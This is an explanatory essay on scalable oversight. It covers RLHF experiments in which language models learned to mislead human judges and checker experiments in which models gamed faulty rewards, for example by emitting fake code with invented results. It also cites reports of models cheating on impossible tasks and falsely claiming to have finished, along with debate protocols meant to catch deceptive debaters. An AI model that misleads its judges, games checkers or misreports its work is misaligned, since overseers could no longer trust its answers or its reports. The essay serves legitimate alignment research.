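In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens to real people. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

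For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and one that imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests of their own.

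The researchers then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
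|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after the training than before. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the training, so the effect didn't come from just a few gullible judges.

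The judges' comments show how the models misled them. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed in full. In one example, a program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier version passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the student's first test.

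When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem.

But the judges had only three minutes for a question about a passage of several thousand words, and ten minutes for a program. They practised on a few examples beforehand, but nobody tried to train them out of their mistakes. The results show that training can exploit the errors of people in a hurry, but not whether more time or better instruction would have protected them.

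### A dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found problems that Wen and colleagues had not reported in their paper. During training on the questions, the model saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

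When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave both models the whole passage, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but shortened the passages as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall during training as it had in their replication. They tested only the general-preferences version and didn't repeat the study with human judges, so they can't say whether the improved model would also have misled people.

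An earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies also have to shorten texts to save computing power.

The reply reasonably defends the ignorant reward model, since real raters often lack knowledge too. It is less convincing about the shortened passages, because developers would normally want the system to have the information it needs. If a system can't find the right answer, training can improve its score only by making it more persuasive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems that know more than their judges, the systems scalable oversight is meant for.

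The programming result has held up better. The training code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, and a strict length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also agree that the general danger is real, and say that training on users' ratings has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial products.

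### Checkers with deliberate faults

More recent experiments have studied the effects of systematic error in a more controlled setting, using automatic checkers instead of people. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew every correct answer, so they could build faults into the checker and track the results.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
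|---|---|
| Moderate random mistakes | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Improves, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improves, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Wrongly rejecting right answers did little lasting damage, because the model could avoid the rejected format and keep learning. Wrongly accepting bad answers was much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned the full reward after about 50 steps of training, which left the model no differences in score to learn from.

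The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. A model can write "Certainly!" and then do the sum properly. But models rewarded for "python" began to write text that looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up result. For the sum above, one gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The made-up answers earned rewards, so training gradually removed the habit of working out sums.

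The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A fault that rarely mattered at first could still cause a complete collapse, and one checker did less harm than another that made fewer errors. An average accuracy score from a test of human judges could be just as misleading, because it only measures how they handle the answers in the test, and training may produce different ones.

These faults were artificial, and the task was arithmetic. Some systematic errors do little harm because the system never learns to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, describes programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The errors inflated the reward during training but didn't reduce accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps. But the review also describes a system that started answering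 in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English.

Belief bias leads people to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and to accept invalid ones with believable conclusions. If the results for checkers carry over to people, accepting invalid arguments is the more dangerous error in training, because a system can earn approval with bad arguments for whatever the judge already believes.

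### Debate as an amplifier

Debate might prevent this by giving an opponent a reason to expose the bad argument, but Irving and Askell argue that the result depends on how the judge responds. A biased judge who changes their mind once someone points out the bias could reach unbiased verdicts, and a judge who doesn't know which facts to check could learn this from an honest debater. But a judge with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading sources and dismiss every explanation of what is wrong with them. Debate would therefore improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the verdicts of those below it.

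Suppose a judge recognises nine kinds of bad argument but is always fooled by a tenth. If dishonest debaters choose among the ten at random, the judge is right 90% of the time. If training teaches a dishonest debater to use only the tenth, the judge is always wrong unless the honest side can explain the fault. If an explanation works 60% of the time, the judge is still wrong in 40% of these debates. The most important figure is therefore how often judges still make their worst kind of error after hearing the best available rebuttal.

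This is also why Irving and Askell want experiments with debaters who are good at winning. If the liars in an experiment are unpractised, honesty may win only because nobody has discovered the judge's weakness. In experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues, verdicts improved when the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging, though the judges couldn't see the text under debate.

Irving and Askell say that the threshold is only an intuition. Debate might neither clearly work nor clearly fail for a wide range of judges. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The evidence that judging errors cluster on particular questions makes the second doubt more serious.

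*Checking the Checkers* reports that in a simpler kind of training, without debate, judges who were at most 81% accurate left a system worse than it started, while judges who were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures come from one set of experiments, and the results of Egashira and colleagues suggest that no single accuracy score could serve as a general threshold.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

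Debate can also fail when the judge has no bias. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that contain a flaw neither debater can find.

Suppose one debater claims that a bridge design is safe and supports this with 100 calculations. Exactly one calculation is wrong, but nobody knows which. The other debater, who is honest, has good reason to think the bridge will fall, but the judge can't assess that reason and has time to check only one calculation. If the honest debater has to guess which one to challenge, there is a 99% chance that that calculation is correct and the debater defending the unsafe design wins.

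If the judge rejected any long argument that the other side insisted had a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could get a good design rejected by saying the same about the argument for it. The judge can't tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because in both cases the opponent objects but can't point to a flaw.

Better training wouldn't solve this, because the judge may correctly assess every calculation they check. A version called prover-estimator debate changes the rules to deal with the problem.

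### Mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving apply these concerns to AI systems that do research. Some developers hope to use AI systems for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, with each generation helping to show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no system is secretly working against its developers.

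Much research on overseeing AI has no clear test of success. Someone has to judge, for example, whether the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a larger one, and people may judge such questions badly in consistent ways. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them.

Suppose a system's work contains 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 82 mistakes and miss 18. If training removes all the obvious mistakes, the reviewers catch one and miss nine. They now catch only 10% of the mistakes instead of 82%, but they miss half as many. A higher share of subtle mistakes therefore doesn't by itself make the reviewed work worse. The work becomes worse if training also creates enough new subtle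 mistakes. With 30 subtle mistakes instead of 10, reviewers would miss 27, compared with 18 before training.

The paper gives other reasons to expect mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems may make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, a system might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Systems may also produce more work than people can check carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow.

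Human reviewers may also find it difficult to combine evidence from several papers. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance of danger at about 33%. Papers by copies of the same model may well share assumptions, and correlation neglect would then make reviewers too confident that the system is safe.

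The paper's evidence that systems make such mistakes is mixed. It cites tests of two models from the first half of 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of cases that it had finished. But the paper also says that people can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily, and its claim that they will become harder to catch is a prediction.

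Bowkis and colleagues suggest selecting and training judges, but expect this to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited. Training experiments support a weaker conclusion. Most training has left substantial error, but hardly anyone has tried to train people for this kind of review.

### How far would a system exploit its judges?

The arguments so far might exaggerate the danger. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, and RLHF, which trains it to please raters, then changes its behaviour by a limited amount. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its behaviour before RLHF.

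In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise text and varied the penalty for straying from the original model. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's ratings of the summaries rose and then fell. People could see that the summaries made under the weakest penalty were bad, so the experiment shows how to avoid exploiting a reward model's errors. If the people rating the summaries had made the same errors, their ratings would have kept rising too.

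The penalty also works better against behaviour that was rare to begin with. The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the KL divergence. If a kind of answer goes from a share b of the total to a share a, the divergence is at least a ln(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b)). That minimum is about 1.5 for a rise from 1% to 47%, as in the selection example, and about 5.8 for a rise from one in a million to 47%. A penalty might therefore prevent bizarre behaviour, such as threatening the raters, while allowing a common kind of misleading answer to spread.

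Another reply is that a system may learn to do the task instead of predicting the judge, a distinction Paul Christiano drew in 2015. Two systems could label pictures of apples equally well, one by recognising apples and the other by predicting what a person would say, but they would give different labels to a picture that fools people. Nobody can yet say in general which kind of system a given type of training will produce, and sometimes the result is not clearly either one. In a 2017 experiment, people rated a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

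Developers noticed the trick with the robot hand and could correct the training. This may be the best reason for optimism, since people can find and fix many problems in today's systems before the systems become more capable. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few examples are also human, and the same answers may fool them. Bowkis and colleagues add that science usually corrects its mistakes through repeated failures, whereas a wrong safety assessment could lead to catastrophic harm before anyone discovered the mistake.

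## Can oversight be designed to work despite errors that remain?

Developers can arrange the work so that the errors judges still make after training do less damage. Their options depend on whether they know which kinds of questions judges get wrong. For example, if judges ignore base rates, a team can avoid asking them about percentages. But if the team knows only that its judges get about one question in a hundred wrong, it has to plan for a mistake on any question.

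### Errors in known places

The easiest remedy is to reword the question, as Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. For example, stating base-rate problems in natural frequencies instead of percentages helped, though most people still got them wrong. Rewording also isn't enough by itself in a debate, because a debater can bring the percentages back in an argument.

Developers can therefore restrict the arguments too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which an AI judge is instructed to ignore persuasive language and to mark a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. The second rule helps because a judge that can't look anything up may not be able to tell a real theorem from an invented one. However, the rule also rejects correct solutions that cite a real theorem without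 proving it.

The experiments with court judges and inadmissible evidence suggest that an instruction to ignore something may work less well on people. Removing the material before people read it would be safer. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people are likely to misjudge. Nobody yet knows which types to block. Irving and Askell guess that people judge calm, factual debates better than emotional ones, but say the opposite could be true.

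Another option is an AI critic, a system that points out flaws in another system's work and leaves the decision to a person. A critic might show people their own biases. Irving and Askell imagine adding a few steps of debate to the experiment with names on résumés. An argument that counted an applicant's name against them might look so obviously racist that some employers would change their minds.

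A critic can also replace a hard question with an easy one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that has made a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the first system defends the function by tracing the calculation. The dispute narrows to one step, then to whether the version of a software library in use matches its documentation. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

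The evidence that critics help is mixed. Warning lights from other models helped physicians reject bad advice, but GPT-4's research questions didn't help freelancers check its answers. Buhl and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that debate improves accuracy when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but that this benefit hasn't carried over to cases where the information gap is small or absent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests in mathematics, coding and logic in which debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. Judges can also misuse a critic's help, and AISI still lists it as an open question whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it too readily.

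Irving and Askell call giving up on the kinds of question that people judge badly "our most powerful intervention". Developers can train the system not to pretend to answer such questions, and can train judges to recognise the limits of their own judgement.

Suppose a large panel gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the other 200 wrong, because those 200 involve a fallacy that most of its members accept. A filter sets aside 180 of the 200, but also 80 of the other 800 by mistake. The panel answers the remaining 740 questions and gets 20 wrong, so its error rate falls from 20% to under 3%. But 260 questions go unanswered, including 80 that the panel would have got right. The benefit may also shrink over time, because training an AI to win the panel's approval favours bad arguments that the filter misses.

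Irving and Askell think that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, since people can delay a decision and gather more evidence. Their exception is an emergency in which a driver's brakes have failed and the driver must swerve left or right at once. Another difficulty is that people will keep asking the excluded questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studies debates on subjective questions, where researchers can't measure a judge's accuracy because there is no ground truth. The paper argues that these questions still matter for safety, because poor training signals on them could make systems more biased or more likely to flatter users.

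### More judges, or more confident ones

Judges might be able to correct one another, but a majority vote makes a shared error worse. Giving more weight to confident judges may not help much either.

Suppose 70 of 100 judges accept a bad argument, and each vote is weighted by the judge's confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. No vote can count more than twice as much as another, so the wrong side wins 35 to 30 even if its 70 judges are all guessing and the other 30 are certain. A steeper scale that gave guesses no weight could reverse this result, but it wouldn't help if the judges who accept the bad argument were as sure as those who see through it.

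AISI also asks whether it would help to give less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Developers would have to identify these people using questions with known answers, but someone who does well on those questions may still make the same mistake as everyone else on the questions that matter.

### When nobody knows where the errors are

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to deal with human errors when we don't know where they occur. He treats debate as a shortcut through a very large investigation, one that would break a hard question into smaller and smaller ones until people could answer each of the smallest. Asking people all of these would take too long, so the debaters pick out a few that should settle the original question.

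Irving represents the judge as a function

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. For each question, H gives the probability of each answer the judge might give. Asking the same question several times takes care of random errors, but to avoid a systematic one the investigation has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

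Irving then assumes that H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions H gets wrong.

In his version of debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark some questions, as long as a question drawn from the distribution μ has at most an ε chance of being one of them. He can replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any other answer.

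Giving the sceptic, Bob, this power protects against the judge's mistakes. If the judge is wrong on no more than an ε-fraction of questions, a sufficiently capable Bob can mark exactly those and put in the right answers, so Alice can't win by exploiting a mistake. But nobody can check whether Bob's changes are corrections, so he can also overturn right answers, and Alice must be able to defend a true claim even then. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim would hold up even if an ε-fraction of the answers were wrong.

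For example, suppose Alice claims that a bakery was open last Tuesday. The judge might have to answer any one of 100 equally likely questions, and ε is 2%, so Bob can change two answers.

| Alice's argument | Answers Bob must change to defeat it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, all of them necessary | 1 | No |
| A till receipt and a delivery note, either of which is enough | 2 | No |
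| A till receipt, a delivery note and a photograph, any of which is enough | 3 | Yes |
| The same three records, all dated by one clock | 1 | No |

Alice needs enough independent evidence that Bob can't discredit all of it by changing two answers. In the last row she seems to have three pieces of evidence, but all three depend on whether the clock was right, so Bob only has to change that one answer. Evidence in research often overlaps in this way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that existing methods such as debate may fail on research tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

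The rule also defeats some good arguments. Every step in a mathematical proof may be necessary, so Bob could defeat a correct proof by changing one answer. So if Alice loses, the judge learns only that she had no sufficiently robust argument, not that the bakery was closed.

Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob could mark only sets of questions that have a reasonably short description. Irving suspects that some useful guarantee would still hold, but he isn't confident.

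### Which questions will the judge see?

The assumption about ε depends on which distribution is chosen as μ. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

Suppose the natural distribution contains a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%. The judge may then be wrong about 10,000 of them. An experimenter who picked questions at random would find the judge 99% accurate. But if the debaters learn to steer every debate towards one of those 10,000 questions, the judge will be wrong every time.

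In that case, each of the 10,000 questions comes up 100 times as often as it naturally would. More generally, if no question comes up more than k times as often in debates as in the natural distribution, the judge's error rate in debates is at most kε. The judge is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time when k is 10, but when k is 100 the bound reaches 100% and gives no protection.

Bob could in principle correct all 10,000 wrong answers, since they make up only 1% of the natural distribution, but he would have to know which ones were wrong. He could also use the same allowance to overturn 10,000 right answers. If everything Alice might say about a rare disease depends on 5,000 questions, Bob can overturn all of them, and no honest argument about the disease will succeed.

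Measuring Bob's allowance against the induced distribution makes this harder, because it gives much more weight to the questions that debaters rely on. But developers must then assume that people are rarely wrong about the questions that debaters have learned to ask.

Developers can at least find those questions by watching the trained debaters. They could then ask experts to check a random sample of the judge's answers. If the experts found no mistakes in 300 answers, the judge's error rate would probably be below 1%, because a judge with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. This works only if the experts don't share the judge's errors, and developers would have to repeat the check whenever further training changed the questions.

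### Holding Bob to his choices

Before the debate begins, Bob has to choose which questions to mark. Otherwise he could wait and mark whichever question was about to make him lose. But he can't write out a list, because there are too many possible questions. If each question were a string of 100 ones and zeros, there would be more than 10³⁰ of them.

Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, a form of debate that uses saved copies of a debater. It works as follows:

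1. The debaters receive the question they will argue about.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff.
3. They draw questions at random from μ and ask Cliff whether he would mark them, to check that he stays within ε.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Bob can replace the judge's answer to a question only if Cliff marks that question.

The developers restore Cliff to his saved state after each use, so he can't adapt his choices to how the debate is going. Both debaters can also take his choices into account.

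The unsolved problem is that Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, including which answers might matter in parts of the argument nobody has explored yet. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but he doesn't know how. Dividing Bob's allowance among the branches of the argument isn't enough, because different branches can lead to the same question. In the bakery example, the receipt and the photograph both lead to the question about the clock, so Cliff can't decide how to treat that question in one branch without affecting the other.

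Cross-examination was originally meant to catch debaters who used ambiguous language to win, a problem that, according to AISI, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020. A debater might call a bridge "safe" because it has never collapsed, and later use the word to mean that it can't collapse. Asking an earlier copy of the debater what the word meant would expose the switch. More recent experiments with human debaters haven't used cross-examination, which would be hard to reproduce fully because nobody can save a person's state of mind.

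### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on Irving's post, the AI safety writer Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε. Many of the questions that developers want people to answer have no ground truth to compare the answers with.

Dai also worried that Bob's power would make true claims impossible to defend. His example uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No method can do this for every program, but suppose the judge always knows the answer. Alice claims that a certain program stops, though she can't prove it. She needs the judge's answers about that program and others related to it. Those programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overturn every answer she needs, and she loses even though the judge never makes a mistake.

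Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and he assumed that Bob chooses which answers to overturn after hearing the question. That assumption holds in the version with Cliff, because the developers save the copy after the question is set. The objection therefore seems to apply, at least when μ covers far more subjects than the debate.

Irving replied to the first objection but not to the analogy. He suggested that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from teams with more expertise and time. They could then estimate how often ordinary judges go wrong, provided they knew μ, which he said was hard. That estimate would miss any errors the teams shared with ordinary judges.

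His other suggestion, which he admitted "isn't amazing", was to raise ε until it began to prevent useful work and then lower it a little. The value of ε would then depend on the point at which useful work stops rather than on how often judges are wrong. If judges were wrong on 3% of questions but useful work stopped when ε reached 2%, developers would choose a figure below 2%, and Bob could not correct every mistake.

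Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought the theory needed a much more complex account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. An ε measured in a quiet laboratory might therefore be too low for a judge facing a skilled, dishonest debater.

### What the debate safety case assumes about judges

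A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the system through debate, keeps training it while it is in use, and limits what it can do, so that a small share of wrong answers can't cause a disaster. Their ε is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, whereas Irving's ε refers to the judge's errors.

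The sketch assumes that random errors in human judgement will average out during training. Systematic error has to stay below some limit: people's verdicts must be close enough to the truth, and the AI model that stands in for those people during training must be close enough to their verdicts.

Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to test the human judges, but they see several weaknesses in this evidence. Good results in mathematics, where researchers know the answers, may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, researchers could check whether judges fall for known biases, but judges may also have biases that nobody has discovered. It is also unclear how much systematic error their argument can tolerate.

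They exclude questions that involve value judgements, and expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. They still expect mistakes in reasoning, and think getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case. They don't believe anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

Under one of their safeguards, the company would hold several debates about the system's final research paper and use the paper only if it passed them all. This protects much less against errors that the debates share. If each debate independently had a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, the chance that five would all miss it would be about 0.03%. But if the judge always overlooked that kind of flaw, the paper would pass all five.

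In an online discussion, Irving asks whether the full investigation, in which people answer every small question, would give safe answers, and separately whether training through debate reproduces its result. Systematic human error can make the full investigation unsafe, and better debate training would then only reach the same wrong answer faster.

### What prover-estimator debate fixes

Prover-estimator debate is a version of debate designed to handle obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains only if she gets the direction right, and she gains more the further off his estimate is.

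In the earlier example, one of 100 calculations about a bridge was wrong and nobody could tell which. Bob can now say that each calculation has a 99% chance of being right, but that one of them is wrong and the design is therefore unsafe. Alice can no longer win by hiding a flaw among many sound steps, because she can't find an estimate of Bob's that is far off. If she picks one of the 99 correct calculations, his estimate is only one percentage point too low.

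Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can, on average, match a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. The guarantee is practical only if Alice makes only a few claims at a time, because the upper limit they prove on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each additional claim. She would therefore have to divide a long argument into stages.

An honest Alice also needs her argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim is judged wrongly with probability at most δ, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρδ, where ρ is fairly small.

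Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies have found effective. Suppose 400 of 600 studies are favourable. If 100 of those 400, picked at random, turn out to be wrong, the favourable studies are no longer a majority. Each favourable study had a one in four chance of being picked, so δ is one-quarter. The conclusion is certain to change at that δ, which makes ρ 4. For a chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. If exactly one step, picked at random, always fails, each step has a 1% chance of error and the conclusion is wrong every time.

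This difference is much larger when an argument has several stages. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of stages. With three stages, ρᵈ is 64 when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses on average even when her claim is true. Like Irving's rule, the method gives up some true answers for the sake of safety, and these are again likely to include mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts of an argument, leaving the rest to debate. An earlier version of their main theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of them found and fixed.

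The method doesn't correct the judge's errors. In the last round, the judge's answer decides whether Bob's estimate was right. Suppose Bob gives a false claim a 5% chance of being true, but the judge thinks it is true. If Alice has said the estimate was too low, she gains 0.95 points and Bob loses the same amount, even though his estimate was nearly right. The last round also has the largest rewards, four times those of the round before if ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future methods.

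### When a few answers decide everything

More recent theoretical papers study how little work a judge can do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider debates in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If there are a million steps, the judge reads about 20 binary digits to identify the step, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and three more to check it. They prove that for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only about this much, an amount that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also looks for methods that consult human judgement as rarely as possible.

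This would save a great deal of human time, but it would make oversight less robust, because a mistake in the single check that the verdict depends on could make the verdict wrong. Alice's bakery argument survived because she had three independent records, and a judge may need to examine more than one of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* assumes that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check, and leaves open how much more human input is needed when a debate depends on people's values.

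A judge can more safely decide a debate on one answer when the final question is very easy. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the picture, but each debater could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater could often force the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel settled the dispute. Honest players won most of the informal games, but Irving and Askell warn that a trained AI system might easily invent consistent details quickly, which people are bad at. Few research questions can be settled by a check as simple as looking at one pixel.

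A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still influence what the judge learns about something else. In a debate about whether a medicine works, a debater might slightly overstate any figure that favoured one manufacturer. Each exaggeration would be too small for the opponent to challenge successfully, but the information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking several rounds together for small errors that keep pointing the same way, which makes the strategy harder but gives the judge more work.

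Tests with people lag well behind the theory. The debates with human judges that Carro and colleagues reported in 2026 didn't let a sceptic overwrite answers or estimate probabilities. AISI lists prover-estimator debate as untested and wants researchers to try it with human participants. It also wants experiments on whether small changes to what people are told can produce very different verdicts, because these methods work well only if small changes don't have that effect.
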